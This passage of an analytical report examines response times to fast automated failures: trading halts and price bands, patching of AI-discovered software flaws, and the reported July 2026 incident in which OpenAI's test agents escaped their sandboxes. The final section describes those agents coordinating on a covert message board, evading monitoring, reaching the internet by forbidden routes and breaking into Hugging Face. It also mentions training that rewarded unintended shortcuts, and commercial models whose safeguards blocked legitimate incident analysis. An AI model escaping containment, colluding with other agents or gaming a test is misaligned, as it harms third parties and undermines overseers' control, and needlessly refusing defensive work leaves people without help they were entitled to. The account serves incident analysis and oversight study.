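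After the opening, senior staff saw an enormous position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit was not connected to any control that could block orders. The monitoring screen gave no automatic warnings, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure telling its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while the software kept trading. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

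Knight's staff were slow mainly because they tried to understand the fault before stopping it. In 2010, by contrast, CME's software stopped trading first, and people looked for the explanation afterwards.

An SEC rule in force since 2011 already required brokers to have automatic limits of this kind. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and decided they met the rule, but never considered what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders, a weakness shared by the patches in SocioHack.

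Exchange halts were a poor substitute for the missing control. Trading pauses for individual stocks existed by 2012, but they triggered only when one stock's price moved sharply within five minutes. Knight's orders were spread across 154 stocks, and the SEC counted 37 whose price moved more than 10% over the whole episode. A limit on Knight's total position would have caught the error much sooner. After the loss, 441 days passed before the SEC fined the firm $12 million, in what it called its first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

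### How long the regulators took

Regulators took weeks to introduce a first remedy for the crash of 6 May 2010 and years to finish its replacement. The table counts the days from the crash. Most of its dates come from SEC announcements (2010), the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* and the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019).

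| Date | Step | Days since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2010 | Staff publish preliminary findings | 12 |
| 10 June 2010 | SEC approves the first halts for single stocks | 35 |
| 10 September 2010 | SEC extends them to the Russell 1000 index and some funds | 127 |
| 30 September 2010 | Staff complete the joint report | 147 |
| 5 April 2011 | Exchanges propose price bands | 334 |
| 31 May 2012 | SEC approves the bands as a pilot | 756 |
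| 8 April 2013 | The bands begin to operate | 1,068 |
| 11 April 2019 | SEC makes the bands permanent | 3,262 |

The first halts came 112 days before the official explanation of the crash. The SEC could act that early because a halt triggered by price works whatever caused the price to fall. This avoids part of the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. It also helped that the exchanges had proposed the halts themselves, and that the rules began as a six-month trial covering only S&P 500 stocks.

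The final figure of almost nine years overstates how slow the regulators were, because the price bands had been running for six of those years and the single-stock halts had provided some protection before that.

It took much longer to find everyone responsible for the crash than to find a remedy. In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the US Justice Department charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to it by placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. Economists disagree about how much he contributed, but CME's pause worked without anyone knowing about him.

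### How price bands and market-wide halts work

The 2010 rule paused a stock for five minutes after its price moved 10% within five minutes. By then, investors might already have traded at absurd prices. A price band instead prevents trades outside a set range around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The plan the SEC approved set the range at 5% either way for the more heavily traded stocks, according to Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC Approves New Circuit Breakers to Control Market Volatility*.

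Suppose a stock has averaged $40 over the past five minutes, so its bands are $38 and $42. A faulty program starts dumping shares, and soon the cheapest ones on offer cost $38, the lowest price at which anyone can trade. If buyers take all the shares offered at $38, or sellers withdraw them, within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading for five minutes and reopens it with an auction, which collects orders and finds a single price for them. The bands slow a justified fall but don't prevent it. If the company has just announced that its main drug doesn't work, the auction may produce a price of $30, and new bands will then form around that.

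According to the SEC, over 90% of the times a stock reached the edge of its band, the problem resolved itself in less than five seconds. One study by the agency's economists found that the bands reduced extreme, temporary price swings compared with the 2010 halts. Another found more pauses and cancelled trades in less heavily traded stocks, though the SEC thought inaccurate reference prices, since corrected, might explain this.

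Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops trading in all US shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards, shortly before the usual close. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

Maintaining these systems is much slower than running them. On 24 August 2015 share prices plunged at the opening and the bands paused some stocks repeatedly, partly because those stocks reopened at inaccurate prices. The exchanges introduced an improved reopening procedure on 20 November 2017, 819 days later. Until then, pauses still took effect within seconds, but the exchanges were using a procedure with a known fault.

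A smaller fault had come from the rule's timetable. The bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of trading, and more than a fifth of all price-limit episodes and pauses occurred in the five minutes after they narrowed at 9:45 a.m. In 2019 the SEC approved narrower bands from the start of the day, on condition that the exchanges study the results. Past data suggested that this could quadruple the number of times ordinary stocks hit their limits in the opening minutes. The exchanges replied that trading firms would quickly adjust their software, and the SEC was counting on the firms to do so.

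### The halts of March 2020

The coronavirus pandemic was the first full test of the current market-wide halt. The times and closing figures are from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and large trading firms prepared at the SEC's request.

| Date in March 2020 | Time the index reached −7% | Change at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
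| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The group concluded that the halts worked as intended and appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Each halt gave investors 15 minutes to reconsider their prices, but on three of the four days the index closed lower than it had been when the halt began. Those declines don't mean the halts failed, because investors were reacting to a pandemic and had good reason to think many companies were worth less.

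The group's members had an interest in a favourable verdict, since several of them operated the halts. A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, another industry body, was also favourable. Investment Executive reported that the study found returns stabilised on average after trading resumed, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened. The wider gap made trading more expensive.

The mechanism was fast, though not fully automatic. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, according to a New York Stock Exchange filing in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021). Staff at the exchanges and regulators had opened a shared telephone call before each trigger. CME had no direct feed of the halt message and stopped its futures by hand when its staff heard about the halt on that call, about a minute later. In those minutes, traders exchanged about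 4,400 futures and options on futures. The options exchanges cancelled some 5,000 trades reported after the halts began.

On 4 April 2025, after the US government announced broad new tariffs, the S&P 500 closed about 6% lower. That was close to the 7% fall that triggers a market-wide halt but didn't reach it, so trading continued.

### What a halt depends on

A trading halt needs a trigger that everyone can see, based on a number that changes sharply when the market is in trouble. Share prices are nearly ideal, because exchanges publish them continuously and investors broadly agree that a 7% fall in a day is serious. Even so, an index of share prices can be unreliable. On 16 March 2020 the S&P 500 crossed its threshold one second after the opening, when most of its stocks had yet to complete their opening auctions. At Knight, the useful number was the firm's total position. People could see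 it, but no automatic control used it.

For a halt to work, someone also has to be able to stop the activity everywhere. An exchange can do this within its own market because every trade there goes through its computers. In 2010 CME paused its futures while shares went on trading elsewhere, and the SEC's first response was to make all exchanges pause a stock together. When an activity runs on thousands of privately owned computers, no one has the control that an exchange has over its market, so a halt would need the owners' cooperation.

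By cancelling trades, exchanges can limit the damage done before a halt takes effect. They could undo the one-cent trades of 2010 because they had records of every buyer and seller, and because returning the shares and money put both sides roughly where they had started. But they let most of Knight's trades stand, partly because other investors had relied on them. Outside finance, nobody can undo a leak of private data or an injury this way.

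Halts can also cause the selling they are meant to contain. An investor who expects trading to stop at −7% has a reason to sell at −6%. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide system that paused trading for 15 minutes at −5% and closed the market for the day at −7%. The market closed early on the first day. Three days later it fell through both limits within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the system that evening, saying it had drawn prices towards the threshold. The two triggers were so close together that investors had a strong reason to sell as soon as the pause ended. The MWCB Working Group rejected a 5% trigger for the United States because of the industry's earlier trouble with low triggers.

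### AI trading agents

Automated trading in 2010 and 2012 mostly followed fixed instructions, and Knight's software was broken. Regulators now also have to consider software that learns. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, warned that AI trading models might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. It also worried that many firms might rely on similar models and so sell at the same time. In its oversight report of December 2025, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, listed risks from AI agents, including that they may act without human approval or beyond the authority their user meant to give them.

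A price band applies to such an agent like any other trader, because the exchange rejects orders outside the band no matter what produced them. But an agent that had learned the thresholds could push a price almost to the edge of its band and stop there, or spread its trades across many stocks, as Knight's software did by accident. Catching that would require limits on each firm's total position and supervisors who examine patterns across markets. The position limits can take effect in milliseconds if firms build them properly, but investigations may still take years, as Sarao's case did.

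## Software flaws found by AI and the time needed to repair them

A software company can rarely halt everything at once, as an exchange can, because its product runs on its customers' machines. The days that Schneier allowed for patching software cover only producing a repair. Customers are safe only after they install it, which usually takes longer.

### From discovery to retirement

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider break in, steal data or cause a crash. It can go unnoticed for a long time. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that was 27 years old when an AI model found it in 2026.

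A person normally checks that a newly found flaw is real, then reports it privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the code. The maintainers then have time to write a patch before attackers learn of the flaw, but a publication deadline gives them a reason to hurry. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the industry's long-standing convention is to publish details of a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes first. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by one of Anthropic's models, according to the same update. That average presumably covers only finished patches, which leaves out the slowest.

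The next step is installing the patch, which removes the flaw from systems in use. CyberScoop reports figures from an annual study of data breaches by Verizon, the US telecommunications company. In 2025, more than 13,000 organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully after detecting it, up from 32 days the year before. These flaws were on a list kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, of flaws that attackers are already using. The organisations fully repaired only 26% of them, down from 38%.

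The security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with repair records, published more detail in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). It counts instances, each of which is one flaw on one system. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% in 2024. The median time from detecting an instance to closing it was nine days, the same as before. Verizon's figure of 43 days is probably higher because it covers the time until an organisation has dealt with a flaw on all its systems, so the last few machines account for most of the wait.

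Security staff closed more instances of flaws than in any earlier year, but the number to close had grown 7.7-fold in four years, to 527 million. Abbasi concludes that people working through approvals and maintenance windows have reached a limit and that automation has to take over. Qualys sells such automation, which is a reason for some caution about the conclusion, though not about the counts. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw finding, so the newest AI models can't explain the slowdown.

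Some machines never get the patch. About 9% of the instances in Abbasi's data, roughly 47 million, had no prospect of being closed soon. If a manufacturer has stopped supporting a device, there may be no patch, and the owner has to replace the device. Owners put this off, which benefits attackers. In the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck found the first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws, 55 of which had been public for more than four years. In the same period, CISA issued a separate directive on unsupported devices at the edge of government networks, such as old routers.

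### What changed with Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that it had decided not to release to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software before others had a model as capable. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Developers had yet to deal with 99% of the findings.

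The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that the model was the first AI system to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Both simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

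The best public record of what happened to the flaws covers Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The May count of candidates comes from the Glasswing update. The other May figures come from Anthropic's dashboard, as Coopersmith (2026) quoted it in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come directly from the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

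| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

In May, Anthropic said the share was low partly because most reports were still within the 90-day window, and that it expected many more patches soon. More than five months later, at least 967 of the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May still had no known patch, even assuming all 629 patches were for flaws in that group. Over the same period, maintainers received about 21 reports a day from Anthropic and released about three patches a day.

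Some unpatched reports pose no danger. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check and says that some may be wrong. Maintainers may also decide that a real flaw is too unlikely to cause harm to be worth fixing, or fix one without announcing it. Outside firms hired by Anthropic confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but maintainers can be harder to convince. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) looked at 34 published reports that an Anthropic scanning service sent directly to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

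The same article, by the researcher Patrick Garrity, argues that the programme has failed so far. He counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, 15 more than in September. The ledger is updated in occasional batches, so it may lag behind the dashboard's count of 629, but both numbers are small.

Checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Anthropic says human checking limits its reporting, and the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidate flaws by November. Several maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked the company to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Of the stages used to describe how institutions adapt, AI has shortened detection, but deciding, acting and making the change take hold still depend on people who were already busy.

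Organizations repair flaws much faster when they find them in their own code and have staff to fix them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using a different Anthropic model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, far more than Anthropic's open-source scans found, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and does not show how many of the flaws they repaired.

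### The Institute's trend and its warning

AISI tracks progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024 and requiring success in 80% of attempts. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then did substantially better than either rate predicted.

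AISI warns against inferring a new trend from two strong models. They may be an isolated jump or the start of faster growth, and AISI says it can't yet tell which. It describes the curve it fits to past results as neither a prediction nor a law. The test also can't show where Mythos Preview would begin to fail, because the model solved the longest tasks every time. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12.

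Other weaknesses could push the estimate either way. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the others. It also limited how much text a model could process per task. This keeps results comparable but understates what the latest models can do. The 4.7-month figure was still fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the earlier models was left out.

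AISI says it cannot tell from its evidence how the skills shown in these tests would transfer to attacks on a company with working defences. OpenAI's agents did break into a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow by about half during a 90-day disclosure window. By the end of that window, several laboratories' models might be able to find a flaw that only one laboratory's model could find at the start.

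### Whether the attack or the patch comes first

Attackers often start before a patch exists. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on the company's investigations of break-ins, estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning attacks began a week before the patch on average. The figure was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can greatly lower the mean, so the median better describes the typical case.

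Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The times varied very widely, according to the longer version of the study, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

| Time from publication to first known attack | Flaws | Share |
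|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year | 148 | 30% |

An organisation that took the median 43 days to install a patch would have been too late for at least the flaws in the first two rows, nearly 39% of the total, even though the median time before an attack was 80 days. No organisation could have installed a patch in time for the flaws in the first row. For such cases, Anthropic advises using defences that don't depend on any one patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping full logs.

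The comparison is rough because the two measures start at different points. VulnCheck counts from the day a flaw enters the public CVE catalogue, though some flaws had already appeared in a vendor's notice, as Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine in *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. Verizon counts from the day an organisation detects the flaw in its own systems. Both measures also cover only the small share of flaws known to be exploited. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's additions to its list of exploited flaws equalled only 1.4% of the number of newly published flaws. Most late patches therefore do no harm, but staff can't be sure in advance which flaws attackers will exploit.

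### Counting exposed machine-days

This example uses invented numbers to show how long the stages of a repair can take. A program runs on 1,000 machines. Somebody finds a flaw in it on day 0, the maintainer releases a patch on day 7, and attacks begin on day 10. Owners install the patch at a steady pace, and half the machines have it by day 30. An exposed machine-day is one day on which one machine is unpatched while attacks are under way.

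By day 10 the owners have patched about 65 machines, so 935 are exposed when the attacks begin. The number falls to 500 by day 30. The average over those 20 days is about 717, which makes roughly 14,350 exposed machine-days. If installation continues at the same pace, the owners patch the last machine on day 53, and the period after day 30 adds another 5,750 exposed machine-days, for a total of about 20,100.

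| Change to the example | Exposed machine-days |
|---|---|
| None | 20,100 |
| The patch is ready on day 0 instead of day 7 | 14,100 |
| Attacks begin on day 17 instead of day 10 | 14,100 |
| Installation goes twice as fast | 8,700 |

Installation is the step most worth shortening here. Writing the patch instantly would still leave 70% of the exposure, whereas doubling the pace of installation would remove more than half. Each day saved on installation helps only slightly more than a day saved on writing the patch. Cutting seven days from the 23 that owners need to reach half the machines leaves about 13,100 machine-days of exposure, slightly fewer than if the patch came seven days earlier. But writing the patch faster can save at most seven days, while installation takes 46. Automatic updates, which many phones and browsers already use, can remove most of those 46 days.

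Exposure increases if some machines never get the patch. Suppose that 9% of them, matching Abbasi's long tail, are too old or too neglected to be patched, and that the attacks continue. Those 90 machines add about 28,000 exposed machine-days by the end of a year, more than the original total. Replacing old equipment, which seems the least urgent step, would then matter most.

The example also assumes that a patch appears within a week. Most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects had no known patch by November. Faster installation can't help until someone writes a patch, so in those cases the money would be better spent on maintainers.

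### Shorter deadlines

In June 2026 the US government tried to get patches installed faster. Its earlier directives gave civilian federal agencies 15 days to patch certain flaws in internet-facing systems and about two weeks to patch flaws listed as already used by attackers, according to the software company Automox. On 10 June CISA (2026) replaced those directives with one that ranks flaws by risk. According to Paubox, another software company, the ranking depends on whether the system is open to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control it gives them.

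If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether intruders have already got in. Agencies have two weeks or two months to fix less risky flaws and may defer the least serious. CyberScoop reports that CISA acted partly because AI is shortening the time between when a flaw is disclosed and when attackers exploit it.

In the example above, an agency that met the three-day deadline would finish on day 10, just as the attacks began, and would have no exposed machine-days. Few organisations come close to that pace. CISO Platform, citing Verizon's report, says that even strong security programmes leave 60% to 70% of instances of known exploited flaws open after seven days. Agencies might still be able to comply, because the directive reserves the three-day limit for the worst flaws and relaxes the limits for others.

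CISA gave agencies 180 days to meet the rule's new deadlines, until 7 December 2026, eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, chose the same date for its matching rules. That is fast compared with legislation, and CISA could do it because it already had the power to give these agencies orders. It has no such power over most private companies, where most of the machines are.

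Anthropic has shortened the time maintainers have to repair flaws before it publishes them. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, it aims to publish serious ones after 30 days instead of 90, and others after 45, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting stays at seven days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress, and the company expects to negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet standards.

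Anthropic's reason is that flaws don't stay secret as long as they did, because different models increasingly find the same ones. This fits Garrity's counts, which show duplicates in the company's ledger rising from two to 1,670 between September and November, though batch updates may partly explain why the rise was so sudden. If an attacker is likely to find a flaw anyway, keeping it secret for 90 days mainly prevents the software's users from learning about it.

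A flaw could become public before it is repaired. Some of Anthropic's unpublished reports of serious flaws have already passed the 90-day deadline, and it has told those maintainers that it will publish in another 30 days. It will also release full technical details 30 days after a patch, instead of 45. Verizon's median time for complete installation is 43 days, which is about as long as the old wait and nearly two weeks longer than the new one. Unless installation speeds up too, a policy that gets patches written sooner could therefore leave more machines unprotected when the details come out.

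### Who gains more, attackers or defenders

Garrity thinks that defenders have gained more than attackers so far. He found 1,061 published flaws that people had discovered with AI's help, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. By November they had used two of the 442 he attributed to Anthropic. Catalogue entries rose 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, but newly exploited flaws rose only 10%. The number attacked within a month of publication was about 200, much as in 2024 and 2025.

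The way Anthropic released the model also gave defenders an advantage, because they could search their own code for months before most outsiders had anything comparable. When Mozilla removes a flaw from Firefox, it is gone from every later version, and users receive the update without a volunteer having to read a report. If developers run such models on new code before shipping it, many flaws will never reach customers. Anthropic expects this in the long run, after a dangerous period. Schneier predicted much the same for loopholes in law.

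The same figures also give reason to worry. Nearly a third of the flaws in VulnCheck's 2026 data had been public for over a year before anyone saw an attack on them, so a low count of attacks on flaws published since April is not strong evidence yet. Anthropic has kept most of its findings private, which should reduce the number of attacks however useful the flaws would be to an attacker. Restricted access to Mythos Preview has the same effect, but that effect may not last. Anthropic wrote in May that many companies would soon have similar models, and by then GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

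The capacity to repair flaws is not growing nearly as fast as the rate of discovery. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), compares the situation to an economy with rising prices and stagnant output, and notes that the backlog of reports forced curl and the platform HackerOne to close programmes that paid people for finding flaws. Software flaws were already the most common way into organisations before the new models arrived. They accounted for 31% of breaches in the 2025 data, overtaking stolen passwords for the first time, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026).

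Evidence up to November 2026 supports Garrity's claim that the predicted wave of attacks has not come, but his data can't rule out a later one. The gains are also uneven. A browser maker with paid engineers and automatic updates is clearly better off with these models. A hospital that runs an unsupported device can't fix the flaws they find, so it benefits only if the news persuades someone to pay for a replacement.

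## The attack on Hugging Face and other incidents of 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents running inside OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw, and they looked outside the test for ways to pass it. Some of the flaws they used were unknown to the vendor, so OpenAI could not have patched them in time.

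Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, describes what the AI agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models. The agreed scope of their investigation excluded how OpenAI detected and responded to the incident, so the evidence on how long those steps took comes mainly from the company itself.

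### How the agents worked together

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment without open internet access. But the agents all used the same internal service to get software packages, and some began leaving messages there for other agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 that used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in the attack.

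Most of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a general method of cheating on the test within four hours. They held back from using it because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would examine their work and reject a dishonest answer. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, but the agents spent days trying to get around one and attacked another company in the attempt.

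*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary, which describes the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI gives much the same explanation in its report. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Their evidence is better than Hugging Face's because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

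One agent became a kind of manager, inheriting the notes of the agent that had started the board and sending out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while that manager was active. When experiments were likely to ruin the tasks of the agents taking part, others recruited agents that were nearly out of computing budget. The group also developed conventions for claiming a job or vetoing another agent's. On 11 July, after one agent posted a way of reading data from Hugging Face's servers, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined the attack.

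Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 attacker actions, most of which failed. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 actions on 11 July, the busiest day, or about five a minute. At that rate, an attacker can succeed even if most of its actions fail.

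### From the first message to the public reports

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message asking other agents for help |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet by a forbidden route; around this time an OpenAI team notices |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the package service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
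| 5 July | After an outage, staff find the compromise and take the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents extract data from Hugging Face's internal servers, then run commands on them |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
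| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI's staff, who begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attacker had used them, according to a talk OpenAI gave in August that Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

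### Where the time went

The next table divides the delays into detecting, deciding and acting. The first two rows concern OpenAI. For Hugging Face, the public record shows the beginning and the end, but not when its staff understood what was happening.

| Problem | Detecting | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and internet access from May | 14 days | 40 days | 5½ hours to rebuild the service |
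| Renewed internet access from 8 July | 11½ days | 5½ hours | About a day to block the test |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 2 days and 10 hours for all three steps | | |

The longest delay was the 40 days between 26 May, when an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, and 5 July, when the company took the service offline. For most of that time, nobody with the authority to act seems to have been considering the matter. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious traffic to ExploitGym agents and saw that they were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff let the test continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realize on 5 and 6 July that the board existed or understand why it mattered.

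In July the delay was in detection. OpenAI had closed the flaw that gave the agents administrator control and restarted its tests, but for eleven and a half days no alert showed that agents were back on the internet. The first alert was about an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which was separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover its role in the break-in if the agents hadn't also attacked its systems.

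OpenAI lacked monitoring that properly covered its research systems, and a clear rule on who should stop a test and when. It did not lack legal powers, since it owned the machines, ran the tests and could have stopped them at any time without asking a court or regulator. Reluctance to disclose doesn't explain the July delay either, because the company told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public a day later.

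Disclosure was slower for the earlier warnings. On 26 May, 46 days before the break-in, agents used Hugging Face login tokens that their owners had exposed online to create a repository on its site. OpenAI first described these events publicly on 5 August, 71 days later. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking them to the break-in, and the agents in May were doing unrelated work. Even so, a warning in May could have led Hugging Face to look for exposed tokens before July.

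### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face was much faster, though it also missed chances. Its security tools produced several warnings during the attack, but nobody combined them or raised their priority in time, according to noze's account of the company's technical report. The break-in began on a Saturday. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend delayed its response.

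Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that language models sorting its security data flagged the compromise, and that other models then analyzed the attacker's log in hours rather than the usual days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models for the analysis, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying it out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The defenders also adapted during the incident, but they lost time to a restriction that did not bind the attacker.

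Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off access on 13 July, but the attack had already weakened. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the main coordinators had stopped. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them but don't know which one. Without this luck, Hugging Face would probably have faced a larger attack for another day and a half.

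### Whether the agents adapted faster than people

The fairest comparison begins at 01:16 on 6 July (all times are UTC), when OpenAI brought a rebuilt package service online. It had deleted the old messages, removed the agents' shared login details and blocked the route to administrator control. By 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later, agents had reached the internet again. That afternoon they had a new message board that worked differently from the old one. OpenAI had patched the loopholes it knew about, much as the simulated regulator did in SocioHack, and the agents looked for others.

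People changed the system itself fairly quickly. They rebuilt the service within five and a half hours of opening a security investigation on 5 July, and on 19 July they began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. The agents gained nearly all of their lead on days when nobody was trying to stop them.

Some of the agents' apparently quick adaptation on 8 July had taken weeks. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible, which it had trained while the earlier message board was in use. Some training tasks had rewarded the model for succeeding by unintended means. OpenAI later searched the training records and found that, as training went on, agents had probed systems outside the task more often, and serious cases of agents sharing information they weren't meant to share had also become more common. The agents' parameters did not change during the attack,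 but the agents began it with habits that OpenAI's training had strengthened.

Some of what one model learned also remained available to another. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping a single agent, or even a single model, would not have removed that material.

The agents also exploited existing weaknesses. They all had access to one shared service. Hugging Face users had left valid credentials in public, and a configuration error gave one shared account at the company far more permissions than it needed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the techniques as mundane and the autonomy as new, and says the most useful lessons are about containment. A human intruder could have used the same openings, but probably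 wouldn't have tried so many at once.

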